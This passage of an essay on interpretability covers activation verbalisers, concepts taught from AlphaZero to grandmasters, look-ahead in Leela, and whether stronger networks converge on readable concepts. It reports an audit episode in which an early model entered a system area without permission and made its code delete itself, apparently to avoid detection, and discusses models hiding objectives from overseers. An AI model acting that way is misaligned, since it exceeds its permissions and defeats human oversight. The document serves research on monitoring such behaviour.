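Denamganaï tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. He first compared the description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The reconstructor identified the right one in all 320 comparisons. He then changed one claim in the right description to mention something absent from the conversation, and checked which version produced a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original did so only 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result could be due to chance.

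This test should have favoured the method, because the reconstructor's output can be compared with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. But Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If some of the claims he replaced were already false, he was comparing one falsehood with another, which would have pulled the score towards 50 per cent. The result also comes from one released autoencoder, so the score for Claude's autoencoder could be different.

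He attributes the gap to the training loss, which measures how close the reconstructor can get to one activation. A description never has to rule out a competing account of that activation. Lek and colleagues give a mathematical example of a related weakness. In it, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. The reconstructor does best by aiming at μ, the average of the directions that the description leaves open, which gives an expected squared error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The last row of the table extends their example.

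| What the description rules out | Directions left | Average | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right, left, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Up and down | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Left and down | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Both of the lower descriptions cut four possibilities to two, so they are equally informative. But the verbaliser gets no reward for the first, because the two remaining directions cancel out. Lek and colleagues changed the training so that the reconstructor also sees a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so a description that rules out up and down now helps. In their experiments, this kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though the reward still doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

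*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also treats good reconstruction as insufficient. It judges each claim separately and compares the verbaliser's usual reconstructor with one trained independently. This would help expose descriptions that work only for the usual reconstructor, but it could miss a false claim that helps both for the same reason.

#### Claims that nobody can check

All these measurements concern claims about the text a model has read. Anyone can look at the text and see whether it mentions a white jacket. No comparable record exists of what the model was thinking, so nobody can measure how often descriptions of its thoughts are wrong.

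In one episode from the audit of Mythos Preview, an early version of the model broke into a part of the system it had no permission to use and designed its code to delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that the deletion was meant to keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbaliser's description was "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic concedes that the model's explanation is technically plausible. Features for strategic manipulation were also active, which makes the verbaliser's version more likely. However, the features and the description could both reflect what such code usually means in training texts rather than why this model wrote it.

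The error rate could easily be higher for claims about a model's thoughts than for claims about the text it read. The activation contains detailed information about what the text said, which can counteract a false claim about the text. When the claim is about motives, the warm start may have taught the verbaliser what a plausible motive sounds like. Anthropic sensibly advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method, so the descriptions are mostly a source of hypotheses.

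### Whether the explainer can keep up

A verbaliser is close to Hubinger's proposal that AI should help people read stronger AI. It starts as a copy of the model it describes, so each new model can have a verbaliser of about the same ability that probably shares many of its concepts. This answers the objection that a helper weak enough to check might not understand the model. But the verbaliser is as hard to read as the model, so people still have to take its account on trust.

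The training addresses part of Christiano's worry that such a helper would learn to give people the answers they expect. The verbaliser's reward comes from the reconstructor, not from a human judging whether a description sounds right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might therefore report honestly even on a model that would lie if asked. The planted model is modest evidence for this, since it had learned to deny its objective but its copy revealed the objective anyway. However, nobody had trained that model to hide anything from a verbaliser.

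The warm start also builds expectations into the verbaliser. The verbaliser was first trained on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking, and the later penalty keeps its writing close to that style. If a model's real thoughts are unlike anything in those guesses, training does little to make the verbaliser report the difference, as long as the reconstructor can recover the activations from a familiar-sounding description.

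In the strongest cases from the audits, the researchers had evidence besides the verbaliser's explanations. They confirmed the reason for the Russian answers in the training data, and an attribution graph supported the account of the ignored tool. Even an unreliable verbaliser can save a lot of work by suggesting what to look for, if its explanations are checked this way. For a superhuman system, the checks would have to work on thoughts that people find hard to follow, so other methods still need to improve too.

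Alien concepts are harder still, because the verbaliser can only describe them in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. A concept without a name might be part of the 20 to 40 per cent of variance that the descriptions don't explain, although much of that variance is probably ordinary detail. It might also appear as a combination of familiar ideas that lets the reconstructor approximate the activation. When a sparse autoencoder picks up an alien concept, researchers may at least notice a feature that they can't label. The verbaliser would produce a fluent paragraph about the same activation, and readers might not realise that anything was missing. To find out whether the paragraph was a rough translation or only a convenient label, researchers would have to learn the concept another way and compare the two.

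## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

People can learn a concept without having a word for it. Chess coaches often teach an idea by setting several puzzles that all depend on it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess better than any human, for ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters through puzzles, which avoided having to describe the ideas in English. They published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

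AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. On Olah's curve, it would be past the point where concepts start to become alien, at least in chess. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. This is evidence against the view that a system which doesn't imitate people will share few of their concepts. But chess is only one game, and people have studied it for centuries, so they may already have found most of the ideas that are easy to find.

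McGrath and colleagues focused on concepts people already had, which left open what else AlphaZero had learned. Been Kim, who warns against treating human and machine knowledge as the same thing, worked on both studies.

### How the researchers found the concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, estimates who is winning and suggests moves. The search follows the promising moves and the replies to them, picks the best line of play it has found, and leaves a record of the lines it rejected.

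Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to another for a reason, and that the reason appears in the network's activations as a direction. If AlphaZero chose a line because it makes the pieces more active, positions along that line should extend further in the "active pieces" direction than positions along a rejected line. The researchers didn't need to know what the direction meant. For each concept, they looked for a direction v that solved this problem:

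make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation at step t of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same step of a rejected line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small makes most of the entries zero, which helps exclude anything irrelevant to the choice.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. Along the chosen line, the activations are (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1). Along the rejected line, they are (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 2, 1). A direction of all zeros would meet the condition as written, so suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 higher at each step. The direction (1, 0, 0) meets this requirement, with scores of 2 and 3 against 1 and 1. The direction (1, −1, 0) does too, but the absolute values of its entries add up to 2 instead of 1, so the method picks (1,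 0, 0).

For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, which made the direction less likely to mix unrelated ideas.

The researchers compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with its activations on grandmasters' games to decide which layers to search. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The positions themselves were about equally varied, covering 728 independent directions in AlphaZero's games and 730 in the grandmasters'. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't, though the 412 extra directions in the late layer aren't a count of new ideas.

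#### Filtering for novelty and teachability

Many of the directions found this way would represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separates these versions must have come late in training, so it is more likely to be advanced.

They also kept a concept only if another network could learn it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the concept improved much more than those trained on random positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per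 cent of the candidate concepts.

The remaining concepts had to pass a test of novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in the human games, and then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using the human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the errors were 0.30 and 0.20, the novelty score would be 0.10. A concept passed only if its score stayed positive no matter how many directions the researchers used. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent, so the two filters together left fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates.

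The novelty test shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, so a known idea that AlphaZero uses much more often than people do might pass. Some of the directions that the teachability test removed were probably noise, but others may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach. The study therefore can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

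### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This leads to the position the grandmaster would have reached, again with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6. The extra bishop move therefore doesn't lose time, although it may appear to.

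A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and the other two pieces are worth 6 together. AlphaZero gets no quick checkmate in return and continues developing its pieces. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, giving White the better position. Without that advance, White would be losing.

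Chess players have long known how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but here a small weakness provoked at move 9 surprisingly makes a long-term queen sacrifice work at move 13. This connection is more unusual than Haiku's way of adding, because even a world-class player missed it, though people can follow it once they see the moves.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and prepares to advance and give up a pawn next to its own king, against the usual advice to keep the king safe. The grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often while improving one's own pieces. They admit that this may not capture the concept and that it isn't obvious what the two positions share. When they mapped the concept's relations to named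 concepts, they found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces.

This difficulty may arise because the puzzles share an idea that AlphaZero uses and people can't easily put into words, which would make it a mild example of an alien concept. Or the direction may combine several mostly unrelated ideas. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. That is a little evidence for a shared idea, but the improvement could easily be luck.

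### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then reviewed the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best lines of play. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

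| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, but the gain calculated from the counts is 9. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

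Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give it a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because every change is a whole number of puzzles, and 13 independent changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain could still be more than two standard errors above zero. But the 13 results come from only four people, so they aren't fully independent. Schut and colleagues regard the study as a proof of concept.

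The grandmasters may also have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. Once they had seen a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, they knew to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, though they note that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. Practice with the format could have helped too. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few that the second test might have been easier by chance.

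A control group would have addressed most of these problems. Other grandmasters could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and then taken the same final test, just as the student networks in the control condition did. The study describes no such group. Without one, nobody can tell how much reading AlphaZero's activations contributed, because players had already picked up ideas from AlphaZero just by studying its games. The concept directions were useful for choosing and grouping the puzzles, and the experiment with networks suggests that good grouping speeds up learning. The study most needed to test whether it also does so for grandmasters.

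Other researchers can't repeat the whole study because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues published the puzzles, so another team could try them on new players with a control group. It could also apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Researchers have learned a good deal about how Leela chooses moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's network considers future moves without the search that normally accompanies it, or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

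Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so researchers can study the activation for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, the activation at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing has happened on h4 yet.

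To test this, the researchers altered the starting position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They copied the activation for one square from the altered position into the network's run on the original. Doing this in one layer, at the square where White's next move would end, reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Most other squares had much smaller effects.

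They also found an attention head that moves information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted White's next move after Black's reply with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

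Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the interventions are strong evidence that the network uses it. But Jenner and colleagues can't say exactly how the look-ahead works, and they chose puzzles that were likely to require it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. The extent of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

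#### Correct solutions that the network overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a separate team (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated the tests on puzzles the network fails to solve. They read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some middle layer but not at the end. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, in that the network represented future moves and these affected its output much as before.

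Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice or an attack, and the network usually played something quieter instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's estimate of who was winning also favoured the correct move over the one it played.

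These studies independently support the look-ahead result, while the AlphaZero study has no such support. They produced no new idea for chess players, because people have always thought ahead. But they make it harder to rely on a plan read from a model's activations, because the model may not follow that plan even if it is real and influences the output. An overseer would also have to understand what happens between the plan and the action. In a model being checked for safety, a harmful preference could override a harmless plan in the last layers.

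### A possible Alzheimer's signal from a biology model

Biology is a more practical place to look for knowledge that people lack. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model, Pleiades, on DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports that it has 7 billion parameters. The model can look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from a blood sample, but it uses so many possible signals that Prima Mente had to narrow them down before testing any in the laboratory.

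Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the model based its decisions mainly on patterns in fragment lengths. It then built a much simpler model that used only those lengths. Given a random person with Alzheimer's and a random person without it, the simpler model would rank the first as more likely to have the disease 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is close to what defenders of interpretability hope for. Researchers took a signal from inside a large model and turned it into something that doctors could measure without the model. The concept is the length of a DNA fragment, which anyone can understand. Like the image model that recognised fish by the fisherman's fingers, Pleiades used something familiar in a way people hadn't expected.

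The evidence is still preliminary. Goodfire describes its work as a pilot study, and factors other than the disease, such as how a laboratory handled the blood, can also affect fragment length. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire states that the simple model also works on an independent group of patients, and calls the finding the first major discovery in natural science from reverse engineering such a model. Testing on new patients is a useful check, but Goodfire is reporting on its own work, and confirmation by another research group would carry more weight.

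Goodfire has also begun to study medical and genetic models with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. When it announced the work, Goodfire mentioned earlier interpretability research on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and suggested that such models may represent biological relationships that people don't yet understand. Finding new biomarkers is still a goal of the project, so it does not yet add to the evidence that people can learn such relationships.

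### Trying the same test on mathematics

Chess made the AlphaZero experiment unusually easy. The board and the rules never change, and researchers can judge a move by whether it wins. AlphaZero's search automatically produces pairs of better and worse plans. Researchers also don't have to worry that AlphaZero is misleading them, so they can take its preferred line as an accurate example of how it plays.

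Mathematics has some of the same advantages, and general models can now produce results that most experts could not. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language made for this purpose.

Researchers could adapt the method of Schut and colleagues to one of these models. They would replace the chosen and rejected lines of play with successful and failed attempts at the same proof. They would look for directions in the model's activations that separate the two, discard those that are common in human mathematics, and check whether a weaker model could learn the rest from examples. Mathematicians would then study a few proofs that rely on one concept and try to solve new problems with it. Finding the directions requires access to those activations, so if the model's weights are unpublished, only its developer and people the developer invites could do it.

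The comparison with the failed attempts would be harder to interpret than in chess. A failed proof may contain one slip in an otherwise excellent plan, or its whole approach may be wrong. A direction that separates success from failure might also represent only the model's confidence. Mathematical problems vary much more than chess positions, so researchers would have trouble finding enough that depend on the same new idea.

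The control group would matter even more, because a mathematician can learn a great deal from a proof, which has to justify each step, whereas a chess move comes with no explanation. The study would show that interpretability adds something only if people who studied the concepts found inside the model outperformed people who spent the same time reading its proofs. Interpretability may still have something to teach, because a correct proof doesn't reveal how the model came to try that approach. The model's own explanation of the proof, even if excellent, might be as unreliable about this as Haiku's account of how it does addition.

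Success would be good evidence that people can learn concepts from a system more capable than they are, at least while the gap is small. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, yet after studying AlphaZero's answers, they still missed its move in more than half of the new puzzles. If a system is far enough ahead of people in mathematics, even the best mathematicians may be unable to learn from it in a reasonable time.

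The method would be much harder to apply to a model's motives. Researchers can check a proof with Lean and play out a game to see which player was right, but they have no comparable way to tell a model's honest plans from its dishonest ones when they don't understand the plans. A model that wanted to mislead them could also behave well in every example they collected, and the concepts they learned from those examples might not include the ones behind its real plans.

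## Whether stronger networks become more alike and easier to read

AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet it learned many of the concepts that human chess players use. If good learners generally arrive at similar concepts, researchers can expect to recognise much of what they find inside stronger AI. Olah's forecast that models become easier to read as they approach human level relies on a similar assumption. But two networks could become more alike without either becoming easier for people to read, and researchers have studied how similar networks are far more than how easily people can read them.

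### Why networks might converge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the general idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A balloon contains a vast number of gas molecules, but someone across the room can predict what it will do from a few summary numbers, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth proposes that the world is full of such summaries, that many kinds of mind find the same ones, and that they are the concepts people use every day. The last claim matters most for interpretability, because machines could all learn the same summaries and people might still not use them.

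*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) similarly argues that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks gradually learn to model the reality that produces them.

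Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why stronger networks might become more alike. Fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than can serve ten. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is a single best one. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly, which would rule out many needlessly complicated alternatives.

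For an idealised world, they also show what certain networks would converge on. Such a network learns to tell which events occur close together in time. The similarity it assigns to two events, a and b, approaches the following value, apart from a constant:

similarity(a, b) = ln [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose snow appears in 10 per cent of all scenes but in 40 per cent of scenes with skis. Snow is four times as common with skis as overall, so the similarity between the two is ln 4, or 1.39. Two things that occur together as often as chance predicts have a similarity of 0. If photographs and captions both recorded every event in full, these frequencies would be the same in both, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and language models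 arrange colour words in roughly the same way. Both arrangements resemble how people perceive colour.

Real photographs and captions lose information. For example, it is very hard to convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that this limits how alike the networks can become. They also think that special-purpose systems might not converge at all, because a narrow task may reward shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

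*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) complicates the argument from a single best representation. It describes a case where two simple linear networks that are built differently can learn exactly matching representations, even though most of the lowest-loss solutions don't match. In this case, the match depends on which of those solutions training reaches, so a different training method might not produce it.

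### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the same position in the list means different things in each. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. They give each network the same items, as images to a vision model and as captions to a language model. For every item, they find the k other items whose activations are closest and count how many the two networks have in common:

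overlap = average over all items i of |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

N₁(i) is the set of item i's neighbours in the first network, and N₂(i) is the set in the second. The table shows an invented example with six items and k = 1.

| Item | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Fox | Cat | No |
| Fox | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Cat | Fox | Dog | No |
| Car | Taxi | Taxi | Yes |
| Taxi | Car | Bus | No |
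| Bus | Taxi | Taxi | Yes |

With k = 1, three of the six neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.5. With k = 2, the overlap is 1, because in both networks each animal's neighbours are the other two animals and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles. The networks agree on the broad categories but only half the time on which item within a category is nearest.

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each one's 10 nearest neighbours in language models and in vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

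The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, so the two shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours on average. With 1,024 items, unrelated networks would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The best score is about 16 times what chance would give, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

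### What the re-analyses left standing

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, when activations have many dimensions and the sample is small, global measures show some similarity even between unrelated networks. These measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all items instead of only the closest. Second, researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck. Two 10-layer networks offer 100 pairs, while two 50-layer networks offer 2,500.

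To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, recompute the best score, and repeat this many times. They then set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescale the real score:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.20, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.125, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. This correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

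Others dispute that the agreement is only local. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the items. These also became more alike in more capable models, while agreement on distances was much weaker. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that every such tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links made up about 88 per cent of the ones the trees shared, so the new measure mostly measured local agreement again. They also showed that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove a global trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. Whether networks converge globally therefore remains open.

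For interpretability, the level of detail in the agreement matters more. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept k at 10 and increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Adding thousands of photographs of dogs to the six-item example would have the same effect, because a dog's nearest neighbours would then all be dogs and the networks would have to agree on which ones. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, and in the language model a car of the same make.

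At least part of this fall occurs because ten neighbours cover smaller distances in a larger sample, as Shi and colleagues point out. But pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 under the same change, so vision and language models do seem to organise fine detail differently. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1 per cent of the sample, the overlap stayed stable as the sample grew. The two kinds of model are alike in their broad categories, which are also the concepts people are most likely to have words for.

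It is less clear whether the newest models continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although much better at reasoning, were no more like vision models than the old trend predicted, and usually less. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this to short, noisy captions. With detailed captions written by people, overlap with vision models correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test across 21 language models, and still at 0.59 when the researchers shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly argues that the result of a comparison depends on the data used as well as on the models.

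However, Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation between the overlap and performance on mathematical problems. Photographs contain little mathematics for a vision model to learn, so this isn't evidence that strong models have different mathematical concepts. For the same reason, comparisons with vision models can't show whether language models are converging in mathematics, one of the fields where alien concepts seem most likely.

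The shared structure is also a small part of each model. Herbst and colleagues captured most of it in about 100 dimensions, while the language models' activations had between 1,536 and 5,120. The remaining dimensions probably contain a lot that is noise or specific to text. An overseer looking for a hidden plan would still have to examine them, and the convergence results are no reason to expect them to be readable.

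### Matching individual concepts

Two networks might represent the same inputs as similar but still use different concepts, so researchers have also looked for concepts that match one to one. In 2023, Amil Dravid and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models, which they called Rosetta neurons. Bricken and colleagues similarly reported that features from two of their one-layer language models, which had different random starting points, resembled each other more than they resembled the neurons of their own model.

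Michael Lan and colleagues extended this to larger language models by pairing features that were active on the same words. The paired features also had similar relations to one another, especially in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that only about 30 per cent of features recurred when researchers trained two dictionaries on the same model. If dictionaries for one model differ that much, a missing match between two models may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. A match is stronger evidence, although both models learned from human text and both dictionaries tend to capture whatever is common in it.

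An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the embeddings of different language models without using any pairs of matching texts. Their method learns a translation in each direction. It requires translated embeddings to look like the other model's own, and an embedding translated there and back to return to where it started. This could hardly work if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

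Koepke and colleagues caution that experiments of this kind use restricted settings and that the results don't carry over to real collections of images and text. Even a perfect translation would only turn one model's numbers into another's, which wouldn't help researchers who understood neither model. If they already understood one, the translation would help a great deal, because they could apply their labels to the other and would have to start again only on the concepts that had no counterpart.

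### Whether people find stronger networks easier to read

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested readability directly in 2023. They showed people some images that strongly activated one unit of a vision model and some that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People can do this well only if they understand what the unit responds to. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models.

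Neither larger models nor models trained on more data were easier to read. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent seemed harder. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is the network that Olah had found easier to understand than AlexNet. For vision models, the improvement he described seems to have stopped there.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in language models the same year and found a similar pattern. In models of 98 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the labels tended to predict neurons' activity less accurately as the models got larger.

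Both tests covered only single neurons or units, which is a serious limitation. If stronger models store more concepts in superposition, their neurons could become more confusing while the concepts became clearer. Sparse autoencoders might then find cleaner features in a large model than in a small one. Templeton and colleagues found many clear features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they didn't compare it with weaker models in a way that could reveal a trend. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku missed more than the one for its research model, but that comparison covers only two models and doesn't measure how well people understand the features. The evidence on neurons therefore goes against Olah's forecast, and there is too little evidence on features to support it.

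#### Drifting away from people

Vision models have also become less like people in how they see. Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image networks with records of which parts of a picture people rely on to recognise what is in it. The more accurate networks tended to rely on different parts from people. Drew Linsley and colleagues compared image networks with recordings from the part of monkeys' brains that recognises objects. Earlier work had found that more accurate networks predicted the activity of these neurons better, but Linsley and colleagues found that the predictions got worse as accuracy kept rising.

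These results fit poorly with the Platonic hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and networks both approach the same picture of reality, larger models should match brain data more closely. Vision models seem to have become more like one another while becoming less like primates. The hypothesis could still be true, since recognising objects in a standard set of photographs is a fairly narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect models to learn shortcuts on narrow tasks. But this kind of drift would make converging networks harder to read.

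The drift can be avoided. When Fel and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, the networks became more human-like and more accurate. The training required data on how people solve the task, which nobody could collect for a problem that people can't solve.

### From similar networks to readable goals

To get from convergence to a system whose intentions people can read, one has to accept four separate claims.

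| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strong networks become more like one another | Good for broad categories, disputed for fine detail and recent models |
| They converge because they capture the structure of the world | Suggestive, but shared training data could explain much of it |
| People have concepts for that structure | Good for everyday objects, doubtful for new science |
| The shared structure includes a model's goals | Almost none |

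#### Shared data as a rival explanation

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. People wrote that text, and people also took and captioned the photographs that vision models learn from. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect agreement on broad categories "from overlapping internet data". The six language models they tested agreed almost perfectly about fine distinctions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but they had learned from similar text and were reading the same captions.

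Huh and colleagues mention that models are also alike partly because researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do. Researchers also choose designs partly for how well they run on existing computers. Models could resemble one another for these reasons even if many other ways of describing the world were equally good.

Networks trained on the same data could also learn the same mistakes. Suppose two image models both recognise fish by the fisherman's fingers, as in Sharkey and colleagues' example. Their neighbours would overlap, which would count as convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as a case of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an activation occurs with both fish and fishermen's fingers, correlation can't show whether it stands for fish, for fingers or for either. Researchers testing the hypothesis could therefore mistake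 a spurious correlation that models share for knowledge of the world.

If the world forces good learners towards the same concepts, models should stay similar even when they learn mostly from their own experiments. But if the similarity comes from human data, models may drift apart, and away from people, as they learn more from trial and error. AlphaZero is the best evidence against the human-data explanation, though only for a small world with fixed rules.

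#### Which concepts people would share

Even a network that captured the world's structure perfectly might use concepts nobody else understands. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this depends on the kind of concept. People have replaced most of ancient Greek physics but have much the same idea of a dog as the Greeks did. There may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use, so a more advanced system would gain little by changing the concept. In physics and mathematics, however, better concepts make better predictions, and the essay argues that an AI beyond human level would probably keep inventing them.

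The essay's third group is concepts that exist only for a purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would think of without chess. A capable system would probably make up many such concepts for its own tasks, and there is no reason to expect people, or systems with different tasks, to share them.

This division fits the evidence better than a single curve. Vision and language models represent everyday categories similarly, while AlphaZero combined familiar chess concepts with unfamiliar ones. The division also supports the hope that an overseer could recognise a deception even if they couldn't follow its details, because lying is closer to an everyday concept than to a new theory of physics.

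#### Why facts are easier than goals

The arguments for convergence are about a system's knowledge. A model that misestimates how often snow and skis appear together makes worse predictions, and training corrects the error. The world doesn't correct goals this way, so two models could have identical concepts but different goals. For example, a chess program trained to win and one trained to lose need much the same understanding of the position, but they use it to choose opposite moves.

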